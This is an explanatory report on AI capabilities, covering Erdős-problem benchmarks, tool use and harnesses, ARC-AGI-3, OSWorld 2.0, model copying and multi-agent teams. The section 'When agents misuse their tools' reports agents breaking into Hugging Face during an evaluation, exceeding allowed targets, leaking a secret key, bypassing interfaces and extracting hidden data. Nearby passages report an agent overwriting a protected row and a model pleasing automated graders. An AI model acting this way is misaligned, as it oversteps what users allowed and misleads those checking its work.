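The source can also be wrong. If a database still lists last year's director, a model that copies the entry will give the wrong name. Anyone can publish a false page and try to get it to the top of the search results. Several websites that repeat the same mistake may also look like independent confirmation. A careful person has the same problem, but an expert often knows which colleague to ask.

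A lot of useful text is unavailable to AI models. Many journals and newspapers charge for access, and companies and hospitals keep most of their records private. Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search indexes and training sets. Better chips don't remove these barriers. Developers have to buy licences or persuade organisations to connect the model to their files, and those negotiations take time. An ordinary employee may therefore have better access to the relevant documents than the most capable model.

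Some knowledge was never written down. Experienced mechanics can recognise a fault from a sound they would struggle to describe, and surgeons learn by practice how much tension a stitch will bear. Recordings and sensors could capture some of this, but somebody has to collect the data.

### Whether broad knowledge leads to discoveries

A system that can search nearly all published mathematics might find connections that specialists have missed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems that have become an informal test of this ability. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marks each one as open or solved.

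In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. The claim of discovery was wrong, but the search was useful because the papers were hard to find and the website was out of date.

The same confusion soon returned. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that an AI model had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used its Gemini model to check 700 problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. AI systems were then better at finding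 existing solutions than at producing new ones.

Stronger evidence of discovery came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". One would hope for this kind of result from broad knowledge, although human mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks.

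Single successes don't show how often AI systems succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that companies announce solutions but rarely disclose the failures, the cost or how much humans helped. They add that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Another DeepMind team had reported resolving nine of 353 problems, but by Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the nine statements covered seven problems, and the team had unambiguously resolved only four of them.

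For a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI published in September 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially important and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

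In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931, at age 18. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing across all attempts, including 172 failed attempts on other problems. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, whose 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

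All five models had the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so the benchmark is a good test of what access contributes. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on the two problems from the main run, at less than $300 per attempt, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. The library can't explain that difference, although the models' weights may contain different amounts of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom report that adding the library made no difference to accuracy on OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. Those conjectures may have had little relevant literature, so the result might not carry over to famous problems. Still, both comparisons count against the assumption that capability rises in step with access.

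Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The page includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so the 17 are not a benchmark score. The published literature can hardly have changed much in two months, so better models and more computing are more likely explanations than better access to it.

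Checking AI's results has become a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website launched on 26 November 2026 where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that someone translated the original question correctly, and some agents had proved misstated problems or results that were already known. Two days after the launch, NPR's *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to establish whether AI had solved another long-standing problem.

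The benchmark tests only part of what mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom write that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds crucial lemmas (intermediate results) harder to discover than to prove. In these tests, Erdős had supplied most of the questions and Bloom had picked out the good ones.

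## How software tools extend what a model can do

A language model by itself only produces text. When it uses a tool to search the web, book a flight or solve an equation, other software reads that text and acts on it.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks how often the 13th of a month fell on a Friday from 1998 to 2025. A model with a Python interpreter, a program that runs code, could handle the question like this:

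1. The harness puts a description of each tool into the context window, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes a structured request, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies the input. The input here is a short program.
3. The harness recognises the format, stops the model from writing further and runs the program.
4. The harness copies the program's output, 48, into the context window.
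5. The model continues from there, and either answers the user or calls another tool.

The program could be as short as this:

```python
from datetime import date
print(sum(date(y, m, 13).weekday() == 4
          for y in range(1998, 2026) for m in range(1, 13)))
```

The program checks 336 dates (Python counts Monday as 0, so Friday is 4). To do the same in text, the model would have to work out 336 weekdays. If it got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would get them all right only about 71% of the time. The program doesn't make these slips, but the model can still write the wrong program. A Python range stops before its last number, so if the model writes 2025 instead of 2026, the program leaves out the final year and prints 47.

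### From Toolformer to a common standard

In 2023, Schick and colleagues presented Toolformer, an early example of a language model that could use several tools. They trained the model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates.

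At first, developers had to write separate code to connect each application to each tool. With 50 applications and 1,000 tools, that could mean 50,000 connections. If everyone uses the same format, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, or 1,050 in total. The AI company Anthropic released such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. About a year later, it gave MCP to a new foundation it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in this format.

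McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. She was writing for the foundation that runs MCP, but SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) also describes it as underpinning many AI applications.

By 2026, commercial models were choosing tools without instructions from the user. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The model answered all 74 correctly. The prompt didn't mention tools, but the model said it used Python to list every possibility in two probability questions and solved most of the questions without code. The test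 was informal, and models don't always describe their own work accurately.

### Why tools add ability

Exact computation is the clearest case, because a computer can repeat a simple step millions of times without a slip.

Tools can also give a model lasting memory by letting it write notes to a file and read them days later. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that external storage also helps within a single task. If a method needs more working memory than the context window can hold, the model can't carry it out faithfully in text, but it can if a database holds the intermediate results.

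A model that can run its own code can discover that the code fails. Davidson and colleagues report that Haluptzok and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles. The small model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when they used all the solutions, and to 38.2% when they first ran the solutions and kept only those that worked. Removing the bad examples more than doubled the gain. However, running code catches only some mistakes. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) notes that it misses wrongly translated mathematical statements.

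Finally, tools can give a model current data beyond the documents it retrieves, such as a bank balance, a sensor reading or the result of an experiment that finished a minute ago.

### Lin and Xu's argument

Lin and Xu, of Tencent and Tsinghua University, try to prove that tools expand what a model can do. They start from a limit on training that Wu and colleagues call the "invisible leash". In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers. Wu and colleagues argue that this only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already produce. If a correct solution has zero probability, the model never produces it, so developers can't reward it.

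The first theorem is about which texts a model can produce with reasonable probability. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model produces the text *y* in response to the problem *x*, where *y* includes any tool output. For a small threshold *ε*, the model's "empirical support" is the set

supp*ε*(*p*) = {*y* : *p*(*y*|*x*) ≥ *ε*}.

The threshold matters because language models give almost every text some tiny probability. By the theorem, for some *ε* and some family of problems, a model with a tool has strictly larger empirical support than the same model without one.

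The proof has two parts. First, the model with a tool can produce anything the other model can, because it can simply not use the tool. Second, there are texts that only the model with a tool can realistically produce. Imagine a tool that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with the tool can look the string up. A model without it has to guess, so

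*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) × 2^(−*m*),

where *q* is the probability without the tool. For a string of 256 bits, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The second theorem deals with a more practical problem, the length of the text. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and one that checks a billion takes hardly any more. A model that does the checks in words needs more tokens for every number. So for any fixed limit on tokens, some problems are so large that the model can carry out a given method with code but not in text.

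Both theorems are plausible, but they prove less than the paper's language about breaking a "capability ceiling" suggests:

- The first part of the first proof shows that the model with a tool can give every text-only solution some probability, not that the probability stays above *ε*. A model that has learned to reach for code might become worse at problems that need none.
- The second theorem concerns methods, not answers. A model without Python can't check 336 dates reliably, but it might know that the calendar repeated every 28 years in this period and spread the 13ths evenly over the days of the week. Then the answer is 336/7, or 48.
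- A token limit doesn't count computing time. A program that tries every possible chess game is short, but it would never finish.
- The theorems don't show that a model will choose the right tool or write the right code.

### What happened when they tested it

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table gives the share of problems the models solved in one attempt, and the share they solved at least once in 256 attempts:

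| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The AIME differences after 256 attempts amount to only two or three problems, so the Omni-MATH result is more informative. On that test, 15.4% of all the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and another 1.8% only by the text-only model. The gap in the first proof allows for this small loss.

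The model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in these figures seems to be the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain in single attempts may come from the training. Training is less likely to explain the gain over 256 attempts, because earlier researchers found that reinforcement learning without tools made models more reliable but often reduced the range of problems they could solve in many attempts.

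Python also helped with problems that don't look like programming. Lin and Xu had another model rate how well a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. Even on the most abstract problems, the model solved about 9 percentage points more within 256 attempts when it had Python than when it didn't. It sometimes used reasoning to turn an abstract problem into one a computer could handle. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain kind of polygon exists. The model derived an equation for the angles, wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and got 940.

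In a further experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for using code early. It then ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem, up from 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

A harness can change a model's score a great deal without adding new tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a test by the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score takes into account how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is used for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses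 the earlier part of the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The runs with OpenAI's context management scored higher and also cost less, at about $17,300 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,100 without it.

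OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same two changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

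These comparisons show that a benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, and that Astra could solve nearly all the games if it kept track of its own work. They are evidence about memory and don't show what a calculator or a search engine would add. It is also unclear how much the result matters outside the test. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence.

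TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement that came from the model.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize cautions against comparing these runs with its human results, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

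Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims an even larger effect. It reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a developer's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

Other additions have had much smaller effects. The library of mathematics papers described in the last section made no difference to accuracy on one benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work, letting a model request several actions at once raised the share of tasks completed from 18.5% to 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. How much an addition helps depends on whether the model was missing something the task needed.

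### Measuring a tool in training compute

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a tool. If a model without the tool would need training compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the tool improved the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

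On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat a model that had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain from using tools was estimated to be equivalent to multiplying its training compute by more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% of its original training compute. By the same measure, WebGPT, a model with a web browser, had an estimated gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test. A model that looked up similar passages while predicting text had an estimated gain of more than 43 on one dataset, but less on others.

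These figures are rough and describe models from 2023 or earlier. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some of the models they compared differed in design and training data. They warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best, and that a high gain may only mean that extra training does little for that task. Their estimate for combining better data with majority voting was 1.2 million, which they considered implausible.

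A tool's benefit can't be measured as an equivalent amount of extra training if no amount of training would let a model do the task without the tool. Even a very large model can't find an invoice in a company's files without access to them. Davidson and colleagues made this point about agents in 2023, and it matters more now that agents do so much of the work. They suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

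### Small errors over many steps

Tools let a model take on longer jobs, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 4% |
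| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The last column uses the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. Real agents can notice a failed step and try again. If an agent repaired nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. This small gain in reliability per step would also raise the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing from 69 to about 690.

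Even the best models sometimes get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people would find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. Most of the remaining mistakes involved reading images, which is a particular problem for agents that work from screenshots.

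### Software designed for people

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and filling in an old web form. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim.

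In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available marks, at about $72 per task. The same model scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically took people about two minutes. None of the models that the benchmark compared by task length completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

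Agents sometimes fail on screens that people find easy to use. On a travel website, a pop-up advertisement moved while an agent was deciding what to do. The agent correctly found the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that could identify the right item on the screen and still fail because it got the position slightly wrong.

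Agents can avoid the screen by editing files or using a program's data directly. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives agents typed commands as well as mouse and keyboard actions on OSWorld 2.0. Working directly with files and data can be faster, but it has its own risks. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the raw data inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it.

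Many failures came from problems unrelated to the screen, such as agents forgetting instructions, missing messages that arrived during the task, and guessing when they should have asked the user. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and fixing them, which helps explain why they earned many partial marks but finished few tasks.

### When agents misuse their tools

Tools also increase the damage a model can do. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without removing a secret access key. Another filled a disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when about 398 megabytes of space were left. Across 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but users who expect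 an agent to follow the normal procedure might not want them.

OpenAI built a test for this kind of behaviour after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

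That is a large improvement, but it was on one test run by the company that makes the models, and it may not carry over to ordinary use or to later versions. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra often did more than users had asked and seemed good at producing work that would please an automated grader. He relied on his own impressions and user reports he collected, not a controlled measurement.

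### Do tools keep adding capability?

Once developers add a tool to a shared harness, every copy of the model that runs in it can use the tool immediately, whereas an office that buys new software has to train its staff one by one. Improvements can therefore spread quickly, but each new tool may not add as much as the last.

There are reasons to expect diminishing returns. A code interpreter can do the work of a calculator, a calendar and many other programs, so a model that has one gains little from getting them separately. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several improvements for the same task would add less than the sum of their separate gains, but they didn't have enough data to test this. Adding memory to a harness that lacks it is also a one-time improvement, and Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for further gains on that test.

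Models can keep getting better at using tools even after they have the obvious ones. Davidson and colleagues expected models to learn more kinds of tools and get more practice with them. They also noted that small versions of Toolformer had struggled to learn to use tools, which suggests that better models get more out of the same software. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 fits this, because both models used the same harness.

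Models can also write new tools for themselves, as Astra did for the maze game. If they save and reuse those programs, each job could make later jobs easier. The programs still need testing and maintenance, and a mistake in a shared tool reaches every copy of the model as quickly as an improvement does.

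## Copying models and pooling what they learn

Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies of it as their hardware allows, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Sotala lists copying as a digital advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made copying central to his argument that digital intelligence may soon overtake human intelligence.

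### Hinton's argument

In the abstract of his *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023), Hinton compares digital and analog computers. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so the same program runs identically on different machines. This requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the physical quirks of its own components, as the brain does. But what it learned would work only on those components, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal".

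A younger analog machine can learn from an older one by imitating its outputs, which is roughly what happens in a school. Hinton calls this process "slow and painful". Digital copies have a more direct method: each one trains on different data, and then they average the changes to their weights. That is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, according to Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

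Two copies of a model can share a billion bits by averaging their weights, while a sentence carries about 100 bits from one person to another, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unsigned summary of a lecture Hinton gave in Hobart, Australia, in January 2026. The ratio is ten million to one. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion to one.

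### How two copies average what they learn

A model with a single weight is enough to show how averaging works. Suppose it predicts the price of a taxi ride by multiplying the distance in kilometres by its weight, *w*, which starts at 1. Copy A is trained on a 1-kilometre ride that cost £3, and copy B on a 2-kilometre ride that cost £5.

Each copy computes a gradient, which measures how its error changes as the weight changes. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual price, the gradient is (predicted price − actual price) × distance:

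- Copy A: (1 − 3) × 1 = −2
- Copy B: (2 − 5) × 2 = −6
- Average: −4

Both copies then subtract a small multiple of the average from the weight. With a multiple of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. If they repeat this many times, the weight settles at 2.6. Each copy then predicts £2.60 for the first ride and £5.20 for the second, which includes a good prediction for the ride it wasn't trained on.

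A single computer with both examples would reach the same weight but take about twice as long. Averaging therefore speeds up learning without changing what the model learns. If communication took no time, 10,000 copies could do a century of training in under four days. In practice, training steps have to run in order, and beyond some point, averaging over more examples hardly reduces the number of steps.

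The copies also have to start each step with the same weights. If they train separately for a long time, they may store the same skill in different ways, and a model built from the average of their weights may work worse than either copy. Developers can't average the weights of two models with different designs, so they have to use distillation instead.

### Why ten million to one overstates the difference

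The billion bits in Hinton's comparison are the size of the message, which can be much larger than the amount of new information in it. A 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits of information at one bit per character. If one copy of a model trains on the book and sends its weight changes to another copy that started with the same weights, the message may be a billion bits long. But the book is the only source of new information, so the message can carry at most about 500,000 bits of it.

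People can also pass on a whole book by handing it over, but the recipient still has to read it. A second copy of a model can benefit from what the first copy read without reading it too. This is a large advantage, but it comes from dividing up the reading and is much smaller than the ratio of message sizes suggests.

### The energy cost

Hinton concedes that digital computation uses much more energy than the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts, and a rack with 72 chips of the same generation draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 6,000 brains.

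The difference is especially large for training. If 100,000 chips run at 1,000 watts each for 90 days, they use 216,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so the training run uses as much energy as about 41,000 brains do in that time. However, all copies of the model share the result of one training run, while each person has to learn separately.

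A trained model can still use less energy than a person on a particular task. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and writes 5,000 tokens a second across all users. A 1,000-word text is about 1,333 tokens, so writing it takes about 0.74 watt-hours. If a person spends two hours on the same text, their brain uses 40 watt-hours. Even if the model wrote 20 times as many tokens in intermediate steps, it would use only about 15 watt-hours. These server figures are illustrative, but they show why a chip's power draw is a poor guide to how much energy a task takes.

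### A new worker and a new copy

Training a surgeon takes about 18 years of upbringing and school, followed by a decade or more of medical education, and each additional surgeon takes just as long. For a model, nearly all the time goes into training it, before the first copy is made. If its weights fill a terabyte and the storage delivers 10 gigabytes a second, another copy can be ready in under two minutes.

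A new copy still needs hardware. If a server has eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, it costs about $210,000 a year. If it can run 50 agents at once, each agent costs about $4,200 a year. Spreading a $500 million development cost over 100,000 agents adds a one-time $5,000 each. Actual prices vary a lot, and a chip shortage can prevent a company from running more copies at any price it can afford.

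Copying an AI system increases the amount of work it can do more than the difficulty of that work. A thousand copies of a mediocre translation system produce a thousand times as many translations of the same quality. By trying different approaches, many copies can sometimes solve a problem that one copy can't, but only if one of them finds a solution and somebody can recognise it.

### Amdahl's law

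More copies also don't make every job faster, because some steps have to wait for others. Under Amdahl's law, if 95% of the work can run in parallel and there are 1,000 copies, the speedup is

1/(0.05 + 0.95/1,000) = 1/0.05095 ≈ 19.6.

| Number of copies | Speedup if 95% is parallel | Speedup if 99% is parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

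If 95% of a job can be split among copies of a model working in parallel, going from 100 copies to 1,000 makes the job only about 17% faster. With 1,000 copies, reducing the share that must be done in sequence from 5% to 1% makes the job more than four times as fast.

In research, the serial part includes choosing a question, waiting for an experiment to finish and using its result to design the next one. In programming, it includes deciding how the parts of a program should fit together, combining everyone's changes and testing the whole. A faster model can shorten the planning, but not the time cells take to grow in a dish.

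### Anthropic's research agents

A system that Anthropic launched in 2025 shows the benefits and costs of dividing research among agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that a lead agent plans the work and typically starts three to five subagents, each with its own context window. The subagents search for different parts of the answer at the same time and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and another agent adds citations.

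On the company's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget for Sonnet 3.7 did.

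Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole job. Early versions also wasted effort by starting 50 subagents for simple questions or giving several of them the same work. Anthropic wrote that most programming tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did.

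### The Bun port

A year later, a large programming project proved very well suited to parallel work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of code. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

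Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out when each piece of memory could safely be released. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.

Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to ban the commands that caused this, and later divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the project. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

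The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, but none of the code compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours, and the agents then had to make the program pass its tests. Even if the first translation had taken no time, the project would have taken about nine days. Some of the later work also ran in parallel, but Sumner had to monitor the workflows and change them when something went wrong.

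The result was good enough to use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the company was already distributing the new version. But the project had unusual advantages. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and its tests made about a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Designing a new program would require many more decisions before the copies could start work.

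### When more agents make the result worse

Teams of agents can do worse than a single agent, especially on tasks where each step depends on the last. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The agents in a team either worked separately, reported to a lead agent, talked directly to one another, or both reported to a lead agent and talked to one another. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave single agents and teams similar computing budgets.

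| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial tasks gave agents different sources to search, but the Minecraft tasks were often too short to divide. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, arranging the stone and crafting it. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

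Using a team of agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern holds, dividing a fixed budget among several copies will become less useful as models improve. The 45% threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, and the newest models tested were from 2025.

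Kim and colleagues' results are less discouraging than they look because the agents in each team had to share one budget. Anthropic's team of agents could use more than a single agent's budget, which is closer to what happens when a company adds copies. But a larger budget doesn't remove the need to co-ordinate. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, or 2,016 for 64 agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Sumner avoided most of this co-ordination by giving agents separate files and a shared guide.

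Other experiments found a similar limit when researchers added agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters did better with more agents up to a point, then got worse. The decline was steep on reasoning tasks and gentler on tests of knowledge. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters didn't benefit from working in teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which gains levelled off or reversed. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software engineering, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

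### Copies share blind spots

If copies made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Suppose each copy answers 80% of questions correctly. The majority of three independent copies would be right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of 101 would almost never be wrong. But if every copy gets the same 15% of questions wrong, voting can't raise the score above 85%, however many copies vote.

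Lin and Xu's mathematics experiment shows that repeated attempts are far from independent. If their text-only model had had the same 35.9% chance of solving every Omni-MATH problem, 256 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. Trying again helped a great deal, but the model never solved 31.6% of the problems.

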